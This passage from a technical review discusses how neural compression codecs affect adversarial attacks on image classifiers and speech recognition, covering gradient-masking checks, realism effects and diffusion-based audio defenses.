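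Räber and colleagues took care to rule out gradient masking, using a codec called Hyperprior as a clear example of it for comparison. Hyperprior kept the classifier at 78% accuracy even at a perturbation limit of 16/255, but the attack did no worse when they replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers, so the gradient had been useless. An attack through a network trained to imitate the codec cut accuracy to 1% at 4/255. On CRDR, by contrast, the true gradient worked better than the substitutes at 4/255. Using the identity in place of the codec's gradient left accuracy at 56%, compared with 36% for the true gradient. Prescott and colleagues found much the same with audio.

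Their explanation is that invented detail covers up the perturbation and keeps the picture within the range of natural images, where classifiers work best. A realistic codec therefore makes S smaller without losing the content, but S isn't empty, since hardly any pictures survived at 16/255. Realism also didn't help classifiers that already had adversarial training or similar protection, and accuracy fell for every one they tried.

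The evidence for the same effect in speech is weak. Of the defenses Zhang and colleagues tested against their attack, the best was AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model to regenerate natural-sounding audio. It brought VibeVoice-ASR's word error rate down to 22%, compared with 56% for resampling and 59% for rebuilding from a mel spectrogram. Zhang and colleagues had not adapted the attack to any of these defenses. Räber and colleagues left diffusion-based codecs out of their study because attacking them takes too much computation, so researchers have done the least testing on the most realistic codecs.

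Generating missing detail is also riskier in speech than in a photograph. An image classifier will still label a tree correctly if the codec generates the leaves, but a codec that fills in a plausible but wrong consonant can change the word.
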